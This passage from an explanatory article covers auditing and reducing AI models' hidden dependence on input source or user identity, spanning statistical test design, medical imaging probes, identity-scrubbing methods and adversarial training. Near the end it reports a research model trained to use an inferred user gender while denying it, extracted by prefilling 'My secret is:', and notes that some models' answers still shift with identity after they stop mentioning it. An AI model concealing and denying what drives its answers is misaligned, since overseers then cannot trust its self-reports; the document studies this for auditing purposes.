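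If the auditor tests 120 phrases and none has any effect, about six will pass a 5% significance test. The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common remedy, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.05/120 = 0.0004, and the result for Tibet would pass at that threshold.

Zhong and colleagues used the less strict *Benjamini–Hochberg correction*. It sorts the *p*-values (the probabilities of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect) from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th of the *m* values with 0.05 × *k*/*m*. Every result up to the last one below its threshold counts as a finding. For example, if five phrases have *p*-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.028, 0.21 and 0.64, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three pass. With the Bonferroni correction, only the first would. In return, the auditor accepts that on average up to 5%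 of the findings may be false alarms.

### How many responses are enough?

Suppose the auditor doesn't pair the tasks and simply compares the two flaw rates. The number of independent responses needed for each phrase is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two flaw rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, and the 0.84 to a *power* of 80%, meaning that the test would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. With flaw rates of 19% and 27.2%,

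*n* = 7.85 × (0.154 + 0.198) / 0.082² ≈ 410.

CrowdStrike had 250 responses per phrase, which would give about 59% power even if all the responses were independent. To detect the same difference with the Bonferroni threshold for 120 phrases, an auditor would need about 1,000 responses per phrase. Pairing the tasks reduces the number needed, because each task serves as its own control. If as many verdicts changed as in the worked example, about 210 tasks would be enough to test a single phrase at the 5% level.

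CrowdStrike's 250 responses were not independent, because they came from five runs of each of 50 tasks. A model may get a task about storing passwords wrong every time and a simpler task right every time, so the second run of a task tells us less than the first run of a new one. If runs of the same task have a correlation of ρ, then *m* runs of each task are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

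independent responses for estimating one phrase's flaw rate. With ρ = 0.5, the 250 responses are worth 250/3, or about 83.

Using the same tasks for both phrases cancels out differences in difficulty, but the phrase may still affect some tasks more than others. CrowdStrike's figures imply about 20 extra flawed programs with the Tibet phrase. Suppose they came from four tasks that were secure in all five runs without the phrase and flawed in all five with it, while the other tasks didn't change. Four tasks would all change in the same direction by chance 12.5% of the time, as often as four coin tosses all land the same way. If 20 different tasks had each produced one extra flawed program, the probability would be about two in a million. CrowdStrike published only the totals, so we can't tell which case is closer to what happened. Adding tasks, rather than rerunning the same 50, would solve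 this problem.

The same reasoning applies to users. If Zhong and colleagues had asked four times as many questions for each ordinary user, the typical spread in Claude's confidence would have fallen only from 0.63 to 0.49 points, because more questions reduce sampling noise but not the lasting differences between users. Each ordinary name has a small effect of its own, so an auditor has to compare a famous name with many ordinary ones.

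### Decodability is a poor guide to reliance

An auditor with access to a model's activations can also use probes, but a probe only measures how well information can be decoded from the activations, which doesn't show that the model relies on it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the two on 230,697 X-rays in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. They used a probe to measure how well each of 24 facts about the patient could be decoded from the embeddings of six encoders. To measure reliance, they subtracted the part of the embedding that the fact predicts linearly, retrained a classifier for each of ten findings and recorded how much its AUC fell.

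| Fact about the patient | AUC of the probe | Average fall in AUC for the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest fact to decode, but removing it made almost no difference. Removing heart failure, which was harder to decode, had the largest effect of the 24 facts. The strength of the association between a fact and a finding explained about half of the variation in these losses. The comparison in step 1 is therefore probably better than a probe for choosing which cues to examine more closely.

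A small loss doesn't prove that a model ignores a fact. After the subtraction, a small neural network could still recover sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with 0.91, because the method removes only what a linear probe can detect. Kim and colleagues found the same order when they used a nonlinear method on five of the facts. Because they retrained the classifier after each removal, it could switch to other evidence, so a small loss shows only that the classifier could do without the fact. A large loss doesn't always indicate a fault, since heart failure, for example, changes how the chest looks.

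Glocker and colleagues trained one network to predict disease, sex and race together, and then found the directions in which its embeddings varied most. Sex dominated the first direction, disease was clearest in the second, and race was mostly in the third and fourth. The network detected disease about as well as one trained for disease alone. So a network can represent race clearly but largely separately from the information it uses for diagnosis. The separation was not complete, because the score for fluid around the lungs was distributed somewhat differently for Black patients.

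*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* argues that encoding attributes such as race leads to gaps in performance between groups. Kim and colleagues found little support for this in their data. The average AUC gap between racial groups was 0.069, far larger than the 0.0015 lost by removing race. Removing heart failure, an irregular heartbeat and age together lowered the AUC by 0.026 without narrowing the gaps between sexes or age groups. A model can encode an attribute and perform unequally across groups without one causing the other.

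Decodability can still help to rank similar models. Across Grisi and colleagues' 20 pathology encoders, the more accurately a probe identified the hospital, the more the hospital dominated the embeddings (a rank correlation of −0.94 between probe accuracy and the median margin). The margin also correlated with the accuracy lost to shortcuts. But the probe identified the hospital more than 90% of the time even with the best encoder, so a high score alone is little help in judging any one encoder.

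Janizek, Erion and DeGrave (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, suggest a probe that comes closer to measuring reliance. It uses only the model's final score instead of the embedding. They tested whether a pneumonia score could be used to predict if the X-rays entered the patient from the front or the back, which depends partly on whether the scanner was portable. If it can, information about the direction has reached the output.

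Even this probe needs a baseline, because its AUC can exceed 0.5 simply because illness rates differ between hospitals. In the hypothetical example, 30% of patients were ill at hospital A and 1% at hospital B. A perfect classifier would give every ill patient a high score and every healthy patient a low one, and the probe could identify the hospital from those scores with an AUC of 0.5 + (0.30 − 0.01)/2 = 0.645. The auditor should therefore run the probe separately on ill and healthy patients.

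Steering tests reliance more directly, but the size of the effect is harder to interpret. In an informal experiment on three small language models, steering towards higher socioeconomic status raised salary recommendations by 141%. In tests with real earlier conversations, the differences between genders and ethnic groups were only a few hundred dollars. The models and attributes differed, but a gap this wide is a reason to use a matched swap to measure the effect in ordinary use.

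### Which cue should the auditor test?

The hardest problem is that all of these tests require the auditor to name a source or a cue in advance. Grisi and colleagues acknowledge that their own measure can't detect a confounder that nobody has labelled.

One way to detect a hidden dependence on the source is to try many cues. CrowdStrike's 121 prompts seem to consist of 13 named organisations plus every combination of 12 settings with nine places or groups, with "none" included in each list. This design lets an auditor pool all 12 prompts that mention Tibet, which gives 3,000 programs instead of 250, though still from the same 50 tasks.

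Testing a longer list of 1,000 names with 1,000 responses each would take a million responses. Testing each name on 100 tasks, then testing the 20 with the highest flaw rates on 1,000 new tasks, takes only 120,000. The second round needs new tasks because many of the 20 will have been selected by luck. But if ordinary names have a flaw rate of 19%, the cutoff for the top 20 will be about 27%. A name with a true rate of 27.2% would get through only about half the time, while one that doubled the rate to 38% would almost always be caught. A broad sweep is therefore good at finding large effects, but it often misses smaller ones and can't find cues that aren't on the list.

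A company that runs a chatbot can also look for hidden dependence in its real traffic. It can take the first message of a stored chat and generate new replies with different names in the user's profile. Another language model can then describe how the replies differ, such as simpler wording for one group, so that nobody has to read private chats. Real messages cover subjects that an auditor would not think of. But changing the profile leaves the user's dialect and spelling in the message, so this method tests only the cues that the company can replace. Real traffic also contains few examples of rare cues, since a cue that occurs in one of every 100,000 chats will appear only about ten times in a million.

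Researchers can also work backwards from a model's mistakes. One way is *slice discovery*, which looks for groups of inputs on which a model does unusually badly, without anyone specifying the groups beforehand. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a set of tools for finding shortcuts in medical image embeddings, includes this approach in its overview of the field. A person still has to work out what the inputs in a group have in common, which may be a real medical difficulty rather than a source cue.

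Interpretability tools start by examining what the model represents internally. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained decoders to read a language model's beliefs about the user from its activations. They give the example of an assistant that infers that someone is paranoid and then reinforces unfounded fears. Few auditors would think to test for that belief. The decoders did better than asking the model directly, worked in new contexts and predicted how the model would behave after targeted changes to its internal workings. These results are better evidence than a probe's accuracy alone. However, a decoder of beliefs about the user might miss a model that reacts to a word like "Tibet" without forming any belief about who is asking.

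An outside auditor usually can't access the traffic or the activations, and so has to rely on a sweep. A developer can use all three methods, and should probably use traffic and decoders to find candidate cues, then matched swaps to confirm them.

### Reading the model's reasoning

A much easier method is to search the model's written reasoning for mentions of the source. A mention is a useful lead, but its absence is weak evidence that the source had no effect. Zhong and colleagues checked Claude's reasoning across 186 combinations of identity and task, mostly with about 100 transcripts each. In half of the combinations, at most one transcript mentioned either the user or a possible test, and in 60, none did.

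The same method works much better for some cues than others. When the notes said that an invented user tested AI models for bad behaviour, Claude's reasoning mentioned the user in up to 25% of responses and a possible test in up to 48%, depending on the user's identity. An auditor who tried only these users might conclude that the reasoning reveals such effects fairly reliably, and so miss the effect of a famous name.

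Asking a model why it gave an answer isn't enough to detect a hidden dependence on the source. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* explains that conversation alone can't distinguish real introspection from a made-up account. The researchers therefore inserted representations of known concepts into models' activations and checked whether the models noticed. Sometimes they did, so a model's report about itself can be accurate, but the researchers needed access to the activations to establish that.

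## Can the dependence be removed, and at what cost?

Developers can often make a model depend much less on the source of its inputs, but few of the remedies tested so far remove the dependence completely. If the source is related to the right answer, removing information about it can make the model less accurate on inputs from the sources it was trained on. Otherwise, removing it does little harm.

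### Balancing the data

One remedy is to break the link between source and label before training. When Zech and colleagues made pneumonia equally common in the X-rays from both hospital systems, recognising the hospital no longer helped their network. They had enough X-rays to do this without shrinking the training set.

Balancing reduces performance more when it requires discarding data. Janizek and colleagues trained a pneumonia network on chest X-rays from Stanford, where the pneumonia rate was 2.1% in images taken with the beam entering from the front and 3.9% in those taken with it entering from the back. Elsewhere the pattern is usually the opposite, because hospitals use portable scanners for the sickest patients, and those scanners send the beam in from the front. To make the rates equal, the researchers had to delete 77,117 images, 35% of the training data. The AUC on new Stanford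 images fell from 0.791 to 0.684. On MIMIC, a dataset from another hospital, it fell from 0.703 to 0.689, a change small enough to be chance.

They also tried keeping every X-ray but drawing some more often than others during training. With *Y* for the diagnosis and *V* for the view, each X-ray's weight was

P(*Y*) / P(*Y* | *V*).

About 2.4% of the patients had pneumonia, so an X-ray showing pneumonia got a weight of 2.4/2.1 = 1.14 if it was taken from the front and 2.4/3.9 = 0.62 if it was taken from the back. This weighting did even worse on MIMIC, with an AUC of 0.648.

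Spreading the writing of a text dataset over more people makes each writer's habits less useful to a model. One worker wrote 24% of the questions in OpenBookQA, so learning that person's habits could help a model with almost a quarter of the data. If 1,000 people had each written 0.1%, learning any one person's habits would have helped very little. But a larger crowd can't remove a bias that most of its members share. If crowd workers tend to label harmless tweets in African American English as offensive, ten times as many similar workers will produce much the same labels.

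### Cleaning the image

Cropping out markers and text rarely removes the dependence. Janizek and colleagues found that a network could recognise the view perfectly, and that pixels all over the image, including in the lungs, contributed to its prediction.

Colour normalisation has a similar weakness. Howard and colleagues applied it to tumour slides and could still tell which hospital the slides came from. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* adds that normalisation doesn't address differences in a scanner's optics, resolution or compression, and may remove colour that matters for the diagnosis.

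*Batch correction* adjusts the embeddings instead of the image. A simple version shifts and rescales each number in the embedding so that its average and spread are the same for every hospital. *Deep feature batch correction using ComBat for machine learning applications* calls one such method promising for tumour slides. However, *Sources of Batch Effects in Histopathology* points out that technical differences are hard to separate from biological ones.

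Subtracting each hospital's average from its patients' embeddings can add information about the hospital. In an invented example, one number in the embedding is 1 for ill patients and 0 for healthy ones, and 30% of patients are ill at hospital A and 1% at hospital B. The number's average is then 0.30 at A and 0.01 at B. Subtracting these averages changes the value for healthy patients from 0 at both hospitals to −0.30 at A and −0.01 at B.

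The researchers who built the PathoROB benchmark combined colour normalisation with batch correction, but this did not eliminate the drop in performance between medical centres, Ebbert and Della Corte report. BIFOLD says such corrections can still substantially reduce the risk of errors caused by differences between hospitals.

Altering the image more heavily can damage its content. Ebbert and Della Corte applied colour changes, greyscale, noise, rotation and normalisation one after another to their prostate tiles. Accuracy on unfamiliar slides fell for six of the seven models.

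### Editing the message

A company can keep a user's name and e-mail address out of the prompt, but users also reveal who they are in their messages. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, remove such statements only when they are irrelevant:

1. A program finds phrases such as "I am a senior citizen", and a language model decides whether deleting them would change the information needed for the answer.
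2. Another language model removes the irrelevant phrases, and the chatbot answers the edited question.
3. If desired, the chatbot then adapts the tone to the user. If a check finds that this changed the meaning, the user gets the neutral answer.

To measure how much a chatbot's performance varies between users, they calculated

(1/*n*) × Σᵢ |*s*ᵢ − *s̄*|,

where *s*ᵢ is its score with user *i*, *s̄* is the average score and *n* is the number of users. Scores of 80, 82 and 84 would give (2 + 0 + 2)/3 = 1.3 points. Across four tests and 18 stated identities, the method reduced this variation by an average of 66.3%.

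Telling the chatbot to ignore the user's identity was less reliable. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues report that the instruction reduced the variation by 73% on a general knowledge test, but nearly all of the reduction came from one of the three models. On a test of refusing harmful requests, the instruction increased the variation by 32%.

Deleting identities is bound to reduce the dependence somewhat, because the chatbot then gets nearly the same question from everyone. The difficult part is deciding which facts are irrelevant. The method also leaves the user's dialect and writing style in place.

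Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *I Am No One*, try to remove the style too. A small language model reads five texts by an author and describes their sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation. It then rewrites new texts to suppress those habits while keeping the meaning. The table shows how well a classifier recognised ten bloggers and nine reviewers, measured by F1:

| Text | Blogs | Reviews |
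|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Ordinary paraphrase | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Style-aware rewriting | 0.26 | 0.21 |

When the researchers retrained the classifier on rewritten reviews, its score rose from 0.21 to 0.35, so the rewritten text still contained some traces of the author. Zhang and Zhang also found that targeted rewriting hides an author better than paraphrasing does. Paraphrasing news articles lowered the F1 for recognising an author from 0.827 to 0.762, while rewriting the features that had identified the author lowered it to 0.561, not far above guessing.

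Rewriting can also change what the author meant. In one of Khan and colleagues' examples, an article "on human stupidity" became a piece "about human behavior patterns". A different rewriting model stayed closer to the original blogs, but the classifier still had an F1 of 0.49 on its rewrites. The researchers acknowledge that a low F1 can result from lost content as well as hidden style.

Dialect is especially hard to neutralise because its grammar carries meaning. In African American English, "my chest be hurting" means it hurts regularly, while "my chest hurting" normally means it hurts now. A program that rewrites both as "my chest is hurting" hides the dialect but also removes the difference between recurring and current pain, which a doctor needs to know.

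### Training against the source

*Adversarial training* uses two networks with opposing goals. In Janizek and colleagues' version, a classifier estimates the risk of pneumonia, and a much smaller network, the adversary, tries to tell the view from that estimate alone. Training works as follows:

1. Train the classifier to detect pneumonia in the usual way.
2. Freeze the classifier and train the adversary to predict the view from the classifier's score.
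3. Freeze the adversary and adjust the classifier on one small batch of X-rays, so that it still detects pneumonia but the adversary does worse.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the adversary can only guess.

In step 3, the classifier minimises

*L*(diagnosis) − λ × *L*(adversary),

where *L* is each network's loss and λ sets how much hiding the view counts. The researchers used λ = 1. If the two views are equally common, an adversary that gives the correct view a probability of 90% has a loss of −ln 0.9 = 0.11, and one that guesses has a loss of −ln 0.5 = 0.69. Hiding the view therefore lowers the classifier's total by almost 0.6, which is worthwhile unless the diagnosis loss rises by more than that.

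The table compares the AUC of this method with the alternatives:

| Method | New X-rays from Stanford | X-rays from MIMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.791 | 0.703 |
| Adversarial training | 0.747 | 0.739 |
| View given as an extra input, then set to its average for MIMIC | 0.793 | 0.715 |
| Balancing by deleting X-rays | 0.684 | 0.689 |
| Reweighting | 0.685 | 0.648 |

Adversarial training lowered the AUC at Stanford by 0.044 and raised it on MIMIC by 0.036. The same software labelled the X-rays in both collections, so different labelling rules are unlikely to explain the result. But the result comes from three training runs and one outside collection. The method works only for cues that someone has thought of and recorded.

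After adversarial training, the network's last layer still separated the two views, but the direction that distinguished them was almost unrelated to the one that distinguished ill from healthy patients (the correlation fell from 0.197 to 0.008). The network had apparently kept the information about the view but stopped using it for the pneumonia score.

### When the source and the label are linked

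Suppose developers train a network on X-rays from hospitals A and B until nothing in its embeddings distinguishes the two. The network must then label the same share of patients ill at both hospitals, although 30% are ill at A and 1% at B. If it labels 1% ill, for example, it misses the illness of at least 29% of A's patients. Whatever the share, the error rates at the two hospitals add up to at least 29%, so their average is at least 14.5%. A program that labels everybody healthy does only slightly worse, with an average error rate of 15.5%.

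*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a general lower bound on a model's combined error across two sources. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) explains that when label rates differ between the sources, matching their embeddings more closely raises this bound.

A developer can still hide part of the source without losing accuracy. *Adversarial Invariant Feature Learning with Accuracy Constraint for Domain Generalization* (2019) shows that, if the input fully determines the label, the most a perfectly accurate model can hide is

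H(*S* | *Y*),

the uncertainty about the source *S* that remains once we know the label *Y*. With two equally common hospitals, someone who knows nothing about a patient has one bit of uncertainty about which hospital the patient is in. For A and B, knowing the diagnosis reduces this to 0.86 bits. The other 0.14 bits must show in an accurate diagnosis, because an ill patient probably comes from A.

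In the COVID-19 collections where every ill patient came from one source and every healthy patient from another, H(*S* | *Y*) is zero. Adversarial training can't help with such data, because removing information about the source would also remove information about the diagnosis.

One way around the trade-off is to make the model's scores match across hospitals separately for ill and healthy patients. A counterfactually invariant model of lung disease satisfies this condition. Janizek and colleagues required the scores to match overall, which is stricter but in theory should have reduced accuracy only slightly, because pneumonia was rare in both X-ray views. Neither condition is always safe. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) constructs a problem in which overall matching limits accuracy to 20%, worse than guessing, although ordinary training works. It also gives a case in which matching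 within each label discards useful features, because the sources differ only in the mix of inputs.

### Fine-tuning pathology models

The trade-off should be much smaller if the source is unrelated to the content. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten pathology models to make them less sensitive to stains and scanners. The average PathoROB robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2 improved from 0.47 to 0.81, but the older Phikon reached only 0.63.

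The average score on 63 diagnostic and prognostic tasks also rose, from 54.9 to 56.6. Filiot and colleagues report no trade-off between robustness and performance. This is true of the averages, but H0-mini did slightly worse on one of the other two performance benchmarks, and GenBio-PathFM did slightly worse on the other. In one test, none of the five medical centres had supplied images for the fine-tuning, so the models had not simply learned to ignore familiar centres.

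The paper doesn't describe how the fine-tuning worked. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, from November 2026, does describe its method. It uses a public set of 46 types of tissue, with neighbouring slices stained in 13 ways and each scanned by seven scanners. The model sees a tile from one combination of stain and scanner and has to find the same spot among 900 tiles from another combination. Recognising the stain or scanner doesn't help, because all 900 tiles share them. Leaving out some extra weights, the loss is

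−ln(*e*^(*s*₊/τ) / Σⱼ *e*^(*s*ⱼ/τ)),

where *s*₊ is the similarity between the tile and its match, *s*ⱼ is its similarity to candidate *j*, and τ = 0.07. The loss falls as the match becomes more similar to the tile than the other candidates are.

This raised the robustness index of all seven models tested to between 0.84 and 0.91. The accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier hardly changed, but for several models the predicted probabilities matched the true frequencies less well. The researchers also used the robustness index to decide when to stop training, so its gains may be slightly overstated.

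Removing the traces of stain and scanner probably did little harm because every tissue appeared with every stain and scanner, so information about the tissue didn't have to be removed with them. This kind of fine-tuning doesn't adjust for differences between hospitals' patients.

### Changing how people use the model

Developers can also reduce the effect without retraining. Detailed scoring rules closed Claude's grading gap in only some cases. It is safer to have a separate model grade the answer without information about the user, so that the user's name and e-mail address can't directly influence the grade. Zhong and colleagues used this method to score replies to borderline requests.

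Even if the judge is given no information about the user, the answer itself may reveal who the user is. Withholding that information also prevents the judge from assessing whether a medical answer suits the user's age, and it doesn't stop the chatbot from tailoring the answer.

Another approach is to let users see and correct the model's estimate of them, as Chen and colleagues' dashboard does. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues argue in *Stereotype or Personalization* that chatbots should tell users when their identity has influenced a recommendation. They found that chatbots gave racially stereotyped recommendations whether users stated their identity or only hinted at it. Telling users would require a reliable way to detect the influence, since a chatbot's own explanation may be wrong.

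### Removed or only hidden?

Training a model not to mention the user's identity doesn't necessarily stop it from using what it infers about that identity. If the training penalises only the mention, and using the inference still leads to a higher reward, the training doesn't discourage the model from using it.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built a model to behave this way. They fine-tuned a version of Google's Gemma 2 on questions whose answers depended on the user's gender. Every answer suited a woman, although neither the prompts nor the training data stated the user's gender. They also trained the model to deny knowing it.

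The model learned to give answers that suited a woman. When asked directly, it replied that it had no information about the user's gender. In examples the researchers picked for clarity, tools for reading its activations showed strong signs of the female gender during this denial. One of the best ways to extract the secret was to write the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let it continue, which required no access to the activations.

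This shows that a model can use an inference while denying it, but not that companies' models do so. The reports that Claude Opus 4.8 refused to name authors don't settle the question, because the model could have refused whether or not it recognised the writer.

Running a matched swap before and after training a model against mentioning the user would help show whether the training removes the dependence. If the model mentions the user less but its answers differ across the swap as much as before, the training has only hidden the dependence. Zhong and colleagues found a similar pattern across generations of models. Later models mentioned the user less in their reasoning, but their answers still shifted. Nobody has shown that training against such mentions caused this pattern.
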